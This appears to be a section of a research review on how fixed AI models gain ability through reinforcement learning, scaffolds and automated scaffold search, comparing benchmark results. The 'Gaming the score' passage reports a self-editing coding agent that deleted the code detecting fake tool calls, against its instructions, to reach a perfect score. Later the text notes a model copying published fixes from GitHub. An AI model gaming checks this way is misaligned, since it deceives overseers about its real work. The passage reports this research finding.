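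V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2% in January 2025. By June 2026 the best score was 95.5%, though the test has the faults described earlier. V3.2 is a less clear example than R1 of improvement without a new base model, because DeepSeek also trained the base further. It took a base checkpoint from an intermediate version, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it on roughly 946 billion more tokens so that it could process long contexts with less computation. The extra tokens probably added little ability, because an experimental model with the same change scored about the same as V3.1-Terminus after identical post-training.

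Other laboratories use similar methods. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent that learned the basic pattern of agent work from fine-tuning and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its developers relied on synthetic data because records of agents doing long research tasks are scarce. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), synthetic data is also central to agent training for Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2, but the companies have not released it. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how closely the training tasks resemble the tests.

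### Known and rumoured shared bases

DeepSeek states that V3, R1-Zero and R1 share V3-Base. OpenAI trained the first models behind deep research and Codex from o3, so both must share o3's base. o1 and o3 are widely rumoured to be built on GPT-4o's base, and many outsiders assume that Grok 4 shares a base with Grok 3. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These increases are consistent with shared bases, but would also be possible with new base models.

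### New ability or more dependable ability

R1-Zero may have improved on AIME because training taught the model to solve new problems, or because it made the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt. But as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on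 single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

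This is good evidence that the training runs in the study mostly made existing ability more dependable. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because most of the models were small and the tasks did not involve repeated use of tools. One of the coding models had trained for 832 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training or practice with an environment would give a different result.

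Later work suggests that further training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which longer, carefully controlled training had this effect. The trained model found solutions that the base model missed in the same number of attempts. The base model might still have found them with more attempts, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct answer.

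Cai and colleagues' own experiment addresses tasks on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each problem and used the results to select 20 problems near the edge of its ability. A teacher model supplied worked solutions to these problems, and they then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

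Those results support Yue and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary training, but they also show that a small amount of outside help can overcome the limit. Reinforcement learning can't account for all of the improvement, because the teacher's solutions added new information. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a small model could solve more problems than its base after fine-tuning on R1's reasoning.

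The distinction between ability and dependability matters less for agents, because making a model more dependable at each step can let users give it tasks that were previously out of reach. If a task has 20 steps and each must be right the first time, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one run in a million, and even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of runs, even if it has learned no new kind of step. This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often correct their mistakes.

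### Why the fast growth has to slow

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it used such a small share of the total computation. If training a base model takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 3.75, as for R1-Zero, then ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only a third, from 103.75 to 137.5. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about three and a half, to 475. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing budget. With V3.2, DeepSeek had already used more than 10% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the base model's initial training.

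Returns may also diminish within a single training run. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this, mostly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters, and found that progress follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run gets 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% with ten times as much computation, and 99% with a hundred times as much.

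The ceiling can be raised, however. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and using a larger model also raised it. Each curve also describes only one model on one set of training tasks. A developer whose training has levelled off can still improve the method or create harder and more varied tasks, as DeepSeek did.

In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* based a forecast on the argument about computation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that agents can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months before. The post attributes the faster pace mainly to the growth of reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 and fully return to the old rate in 2027.

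Progress has since sped up instead, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, which the forecast had listed as a way it could be wrong. The limit on reinforcement learning's share of computation may therefore still apply, with other sources of progress making up for it. The estimate also doesn't separate progress due to further training from progress due to new base models.

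### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A model can adapt through training to a whole scaffold, including its rules for managing context, just as Claude works better with the standard tools it trained on. Some of the performance credited to a scaffold may therefore come from the model's weights. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, when run in Claude Code. They speculate that Anthropic may have developed the models and Claude Code together, but stress that their data can't confirm this.

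DeepSeek-V3.2's performance can depend on the scaffold it runs in. Its format keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context when a tool result arrives, but removes it when the user sends a new message. Some scaffolds, including Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages, so the model loses its earlier reasoning at every step. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in these scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 46.4% in Claude Code with reasoning and 37.1% without it, so users of an incompatible scaffold could lose much of that 9.3-point advantage.

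The dependence is not always large. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.2 scored 73.1% in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 72% and 74% in several other settings, including Claude Code and Roo Code. A developer could separate the effects of the scaffold and the weights by training one copy of a model in each of two scaffolds, then testing both copies in both. If each copy did better in the scaffold it had trained in, the extra gain would come from the combination of scaffold and weights, and a test that changed only one of them could not attribute the gain to either.

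## Automatic search for better scaffolds

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still adapt the scaffold to the model. Doing this by hand is slow, because the developer has to read logs of failed runs, guess the cause, edit a prompt or tool, and rerun the tests. Since 2024, researchers have used models to automate more and more of this work.

### How the search works

A scaffold consists of code and text, so a coding agent can edit it like any other program. Most search methods use some version of this loop:

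1. Software runs the fixed model in a starting scaffold on a set of tasks, then saves the code, score and logs in an archive.
2. A model called the proposer reads part of the archive and writes a changed scaffold.
3. Software scores the new scaffold on the tasks and, if it works at all, adds it to the archive.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out, and the developer keeps the scaffold with the best score.

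For the online shop, the proposer might notice that the agent often stops after one test passes. It could then add a rule that runs every test before the agent can finish.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), an early example, used GPT-4 to write scaffolds for GPT-3.5 over 30 rounds, starting from published designs such as voting among several answers. On questions not used in the search, the best scaffold found this way scored 53.4% in mathematics, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made design. In graduate-level science the gap was smaller, 34.6% against 31.6%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 didn't know enough science for any scaffold to help much.

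The gains carried over to other models and to some other tasks. On visual puzzles, a scaffold found with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% with Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-made one. Scaffolds found on mathematics also helped with reading comprehension but made little difference to general knowledge. All of these tasks required a single answer, so the results provide little evidence about long agent runs.

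El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that this kind of search benefited little from its own history. The chosen scaffolds averaged 52.2% on new questions from four tests when the proposer was given every earlier design, and 55.9% when it was given only the seven original designs. The search was also expensive. On two of the tests, the new scaffold became cheaper per correct answer only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did.

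### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their coding agent edits its own scaffold, and software then scores the new version on programming tasks. They hope that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself.

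The search does not always build on the best agent so far. It picks each parent with a probability proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score and n is the number of working successors it has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no successors gets a weight of 0.5. After four successors its weight falls to 0.1, while an agent that solves 20% and has no successors gets a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore still picks weak agents occasionally, in case one contains an idea that proves useful later.

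The first agent had only a shell and an editor that replaced whole files. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, a search with o3-mini raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench when it always built on the highest-scoring agent, and only 23.0% when it kept just the latest version.

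People had already discovered most of the improvements. The agent gave itself an editor that could view selected lines and replace an exact piece of text, and it began to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The search clearly worked, but much of the gain came from fixing a very poor starting scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting scaffold and 59.5% in the one that the search found, while Anthropic had reported 70.3% for the same model.

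### Searches on Terminal-Bench

In 2026 many researchers moved to Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code as the proposer and let it search the full code and logs of every earlier scaffold. Unlike scores, the logs can show why a scaffold failed. In a separate text-classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the proposer had the logs and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

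A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and took a few hours. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two hand-made scaffolds the search started from. That gain amounts to one or two tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%. Another hand-made scaffold had a reported score of 81.8% with Opus, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published code.

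*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent whose only tool was a shell. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the logs and wrote the edits to the scaffold. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The same model scored 71.9% in OpenAI's Codex.

When each type of change was added to the starting scaffold by itself, notes from earlier runs raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3, and code that intervenes between steps by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3, partly because several changes made the agent recheck its work, which wasted steps when they were combined.

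The model also had to predict which tasks each round of edits would fix and which it would break. It predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the new failures, which was about twice as good as guessing. The search therefore still needs testing, because the model misses most of the failures its edits cause.

### Cost, luck and overfitting

Testing is the main expense. Scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. To save money, they tried each new agent on 10 tasks first, and only about half could still edit code. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that evaluation becomes more expensive as agents and tasks become more complex.

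Because of this cost, researchers are tempted to report results on the same tasks they used for the search. Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both did so on Terminal-Bench, and *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) defends the practice on the grounds that the test is too small and expensive to split. But picking the scaffold with the highest score favors lucky runs, so its score partly reflects luck. Suppose ten scaffolds each have a 70% chance of solving each of 89 tasks. With one run per task, the best of the ten scores will average about 77% by chance alone. With two runs per task, it will average about 75%. Real scores vary less than this, because agents solve some tasks every time and others never.

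A scaffold can also be genuinely better at the tasks in the search but no better at others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7% on the full test. These are the main checks on whether the gains carried over:

| Search | New setting | Starting scaffold | Found scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Same test, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
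| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | Same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The DeepSeek result came from fresh runs with another model, so luck can't explain it, but those runs used the same 89 tasks. On new tasks, Lin and colleagues' scaffold solved about two more problems out of 500, although it used 12% fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues had more success in mathematics, where a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised five models' average score on 200 new problems by 4.7 points. An ordinary keyword search achieved most of that gain, scoring 1.3 points lower than the new scaffold.

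*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) is the most direct challenge. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' method on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose a scaffold using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

They also compared the search with repeated attempts on the same budget, giving both access to the test results. A single run in the best scaffold scored 69.7% on average, up from 67.6%. The search solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one of its five rounds, but five independent attempts in the original scaffold solved 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from trying each task five times.

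This comparison is slightly biased against the search, because a good scaffold can be reused while repeated attempts cost money on every task. The test on new tasks avoids this problem, but it is so small that it could miss a gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also ran five rounds instead of ten, and turned off a helper that collects ideas from public coding agents, because it could import tricks tuned to the same test.

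Later results are mixed. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined three search methods in 25 settings, and in some settings the new scaffold did worse than the original on tasks not used in the search. *Raven* (2026) reports that the HarnessBank method improved a fixed Qwen3.6-27B on held-out tasks in several fields, including mathematics and professional work. Overfitting is therefore common but not inevitable, and a high score on the search tasks alone is poor evidence that a scaffold is better.

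### Gaming the score

A search can also raise the score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. Their software added special markers to the record of every real call, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call.

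One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, even though its instructions prohibited changing them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the software could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so a developer who chose the agent with the highest score would have picked the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agent, after finding that it cheated more often when it could see the code. Lin and colleagues go further and prevent the proposer from editing the verifier, switching models or increasing the reasoning budget. These restrictions block the obvious shortcuts, but they don't help if the tests accept bad work.

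### Whether this is self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies only part of itself. Its weights, scoring and rules for choosing parents never change, and a separate model, o1, reads the logs and suggests improvements. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also make the improvement procedure editable. Lin and colleagues' system uses one model for every job, but one agent edits another agent's scaffold rather than its own.

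A stricter test is whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agent could not improve later edits. This version scored 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot tasks, while the full system scored 50.0% and 38.0%. The difference is evidence for self-improvement, but the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench.

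*VERSE* (2026) tried the same idea on Terminal-Bench and found no such effect. Letting the proposer edit its own scaffold left the selected agent's score at 37.1%. Letting it test a draft edit on a task before submitting it raised the score to 39.0%, and doing both worked best. The search was run only once per version, so differences this small are weak evidence. Still, they show no sign that improvements compound, and most of these systems are better described as "automated engineering" than as "self-improvement".

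### How far a fixed model can go

Those who expect large further gains can point out that a scaffold can be any program, and that searches have tried only a few dozen at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold still determines how the agent detects mistakes and recovers from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers similarly expect harder tasks to keep requiring external memory, advanced tools and independent checking, however good models become.

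The best evidence for this view comes from unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores measure how efficiently the player finishes compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 in a good fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools while playing. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote tools for tasks such as comparing two frames of a game. However, each scaffold was for one game, so these gains show that a fixed model can adapt to a task, not that it found a better general scaffold.

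Some people expect different scaffolds to end up with similar scores because they think a good model needs little from its scaffold. Lin and colleagues' scaffold added 5.1 to 10.1 points to three weaker models but only 2.3 points to GPT-5.4 at other reasoning settings. *Harness-Delta Attribution* reports gains of 10.4% and 27.1% on SWE-bench for a small Qwen model, and none for Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, and that most remaining failures are reasoning failures.

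Both views fit the results so far because they mostly concern different tasks. Scaffolds do seem to converge on familiar programming tests with a strong model, but there is still a lot to gain from better scaffolds on long, unfamiliar tasks with frequent feedback. The fixed model limits the search in both cases, since it often has to both write and use the improvements. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only when coding agents improved greatly around early 2026.

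A new model can also beat the results that a search achieves with an older one. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, which used a scaffold called VISTA, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 when it could rewrite only its memory. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

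## What the scaffold adds when the model stays the same

Better tools, repeated attempts and automatic search can all raise a fixed model's score, but gains on different tests are hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points on a software repair test. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed converting every gain into a common unit, the extra training computation that would have produced the same gain.

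### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to grow for the plain model to reach the same score as the improved one.

Suppose that on some test each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points, and a new scaffold adds 7. The gain is then 10^(7/10), or about 5, so on this test the scaffold is worth as much as training the model with five times the computation. In general, if the scaffold adds g points and a tenfold increase in computation adds s points:

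compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

The formula gives strange results when extra training barely helps. If ten times as much training computation adds only 1 point, the same 7-point improvement counts as a ten-million-fold gain, although the scaffold is no better than before. If a plain model can't do the task at all, as with browsing the web, no amount of training computation would match the scaffold, so the formula gives no meaningful figure.

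Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. They ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. On that test, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The tools did not significantly improve Toolformer's translation.

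These are some of the paper's estimates, with examples from all five of its kinds of enhancement:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on some tests | Unchanged | Yes |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one test, less on others | 5 to 50 times | No |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times | No |
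| LATS, an agent scaffold | More than 10 on short programming tasks | About 80 times | No |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | 200 times | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | Unchanged | Yes |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | Unchanged | Yes |

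The best gains for each technique in the full table range from about 6x to more than 3,900x. Later summaries give narrower ranges. In one published with the research group Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues give 5 to 20x in the subtitle and 5 to 30x in the text, while Gundlach and colleagues give 10 to 100x. No single range describes the results well, because the gain from one technique can vary enormously between tests. Only the three techniques in the table that need no extra training are improvements in the strict sense, and two of them make each use at least ten times as expensive.

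Some of the estimates are also fragile. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, LATS scored 71 and ReAct 32. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with an estimated ten times the training computation, so the 39-point gain from ReAct to LATS is treated as equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. That calculation extrapolates far beyond the two models it is based on, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

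The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests when it was recalculated with data from another family of models. The original estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size, so extra computation looked less useful than it was. The seven tests also involved less mathematics, which probably lowered the figure too.

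Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, since multiplying the separate gains would quickly give absurd totals, but they had too little data to check. They hoped later researchers would compare agent scaffolds with each other. Most studies since have done so, measuring accuracy and price instead of training computation.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publicly reports the accuracy and cost of models on agent benchmarks. It runs many models in more than one scaffold. Each benchmark typically has its own specialist scaffold, and there is also a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

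Gundlach and colleagues used its data on 18 models to compare the general scaffold with specialist ones. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, which they equate to roughly two years of falling prices. Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

The effect of a scaffold can depend on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of analysing scientific data, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the set of practical questions, switching to a scaffold built for web research helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues contrast this mixed result with most technical advances in AI, which help nearly every model.

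In the same study, price and the choice of test together accounted for 52% of the variation in scores. The scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than the model did.

That finding calls for some caution, because most specialist scaffolds appear on only one test and each test includes only a few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the same leaderboard with a method designed for such patchy data. It found no clear difference between the overall effects of the model and the scaffold, but an 84% probability that scaffolds matter more than models for which tasks an agent solves. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but solve quite different tasks.

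The leaderboard's largest gaps come from a set of 50 software problems drawn from SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, also a gap of 34 points. Most likely, the general scaffold is badly suited to repairing software. The very simple mini-SWE-agent has done much better on the full test, so a good result doesn't require an elaborate scaffold.

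When outside evaluators compared scaffolds on the full SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. This fits the idea that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### One model at 38%, 48% and 62%

Large gaps also appear outside programming. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on spatial biology, which measures how active genes are at different places in a piece of tissue. In each of the 146 problems, the agent receives real experimental data and must produce the result of the next analysis step, which a program checks. The researchers ran every problem three times.

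| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 45.1% |
| Latch, built for biology | 61.7% | Not tested |

The Latch scaffold added 23 points to Opus 4.5's score, more than twice the gap between the two models in the basic scaffold. It helped most in quality control, where the score rose from 21.7% to 55.8%. In spatial analysis, it added less than 5 points and did worse than Claude Code.

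Workman and colleagues work for LatchBio, which makes the winning scaffold. They may well have built it for the kinds of problem they tested it on, so its advantage could be smaller on biology problems that someone else chose.

The basic scaffold also seems to have been a weak baseline. Opus 4.5 averaged fewer than three steps per problem in it, and succeeded in 26% of one-step runs and 50% of runs with six or more steps. Longer runs may have differed in other ways, but some of the benefit of the better scaffolds probably came from keeping the model working longer. Workman and colleagues similarly report that these scaffolds helped mainly with problems that need many steps.

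### Programming tests where the scaffold hardly matters

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), a repaired version of the SWE-bench Pro programming test, suggests the opposite. It tested three openly available models on all 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds. These were mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, Pi and OpenCode. Kimi K3's score varied by only 1.7 points across the scaffolds. Its score and GLM-5.3's both varied much less than that of Inkling, a weaker model.

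Across all the runs, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, differences between models explained 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds explained 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was unexplained variation between individual runs.

The scaffold could affect token use much more than scores. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi with 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent with 2.6 million. GLM-5.3, however, used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so a scaffold that saves tokens with one model may save none with another. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same scaffold.

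METR's results also suggest that good scaffolds perform similarly on software tasks. METR normally measures task length with its own general-purpose scaffolds. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that these are almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so METR's results miss much of the recent progress. The suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into those products.

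METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares how Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 perform in their own companies' scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and in METR's. Neither commercial scaffold did better than METR's. But METR's estimates have large margins of error, as a reply to the post written on METR's behalf concedes, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage. Claude Code and Codex may also be better in ways that METR does not measure, such as how easily a programmer can follow and correct the work.

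### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers report variance. The 0.3% figure for SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a share of the variation among single runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. Most of that variation comes from task difficulty and luck, so even an important scaffold explains little of it. On SpatialBench, the differences between scores of 38%, 48% and 62% would account for less than 4% of the variation among single runs. Comparing the 0.3% with the model's 2.7% is more informative, and it still shows that the scaffold mattered much less than the model on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

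The starting point makes a large difference too. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds of increasing quality, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls, shorten the context or check the model's work. The full one did all three and could return to an earlier point if a run went wrong. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the scaffold can matter more than the model. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Zhang and colleagues also chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small. A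 developer deciding between those three models should probably work on the scaffold first, but the result is little help in choosing between a weak model and a strong one.

Scaffolds can also differ in whether they let the model look up published answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This large gap for a strong model seems to contradict the results on the repaired test. But while repairing the test, its developers found that one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those solutions held up after the developers blocked access to GitHub. They then allowed agents to connect only to the model. Some of the gap on the original test may therefore be due to internet access, though the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

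The repaired test has a different weakness. Most scores are above 90%, so good scaffolds have little room to show an advantage. On the 51 hardest tasks, which the test's developers also report, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, and Inkling solved 21 to 32. The two stronger models still had room to improve on these tasks, so a ceiling on scores can't explain why their results varied so little.

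More likely, these models have learned to work well with any competent programming scaffold, as we would expect from training on coding tasks with a shell. Spatial biology is less familiar to them, so a specialist scaffold can still supply a lot that they lack. The same could be true of a particular company's procedures, which no model has seen in training.

Several results fit the idea that stronger models need less help. On SpatialBench, for example, Claude Code added 17 points to Sonnet 4.5's score but only 10 to that of the stronger Opus 4.5. But in 2023, when small models could not use tools well or reason usefully step by step, Davidson and colleagues found that larger models tended to benefit more. A scaffold probably helps most when the model is good enough to use it but not good enough to manage without it. As models improve, the tasks where scaffolds help most get harder, which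 may be why Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so.

### Rankings that change with the scaffold

Changing the scaffold can change the order of models on a leaderboard, because scaffolds don't help every model equally. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from the general scaffold to the specialist one, compared with 50% if the order were random. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

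Hardy and colleagues measured this problem with a reliability score from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in results that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across the leaderboard's nine tests, the score was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide to which complete agent did best on a given test, but can be a poor guide to which model is best.

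Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because the same few scaffolds would still give the same models an advantage. To rank models across many kinds of agent work, they recommend using a few tasks from each of several tests. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine tests instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

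Two of the leaderboard's findings look inconsistent. Gundlach and colleagues report that the order of models on CORE-Bench, which tests reproducing scientific results, partly reversed between its specialist scaffold and Claude Code, but Hardy and colleagues found that CORE-Bench had the most consistent rankings of the nine benchmarks. The Claude Code results cover only Claude models, which are probably closer in ability than the full set, so smaller effects could change their order.

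A more controlled experiment also found changes in rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four openly available models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with rules based on European law, such as a 14-day right to withdraw from a loan. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4.8 points. But Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the bank's rules (82.1%). DeepSeek-V4.1-flash varied by less than 2 points. The margins of error overlap for models next to each other in the ranking, so their exact order is uncertain, but the results are a reason to be cautious about tests that use a single scaffold.

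A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents collected trade records from an unreliable database. The scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page and removed duplicates. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it checked the form of the submitted records but not whether they were true. When eight models had to make the decisions themselves and were scored against the correct records, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

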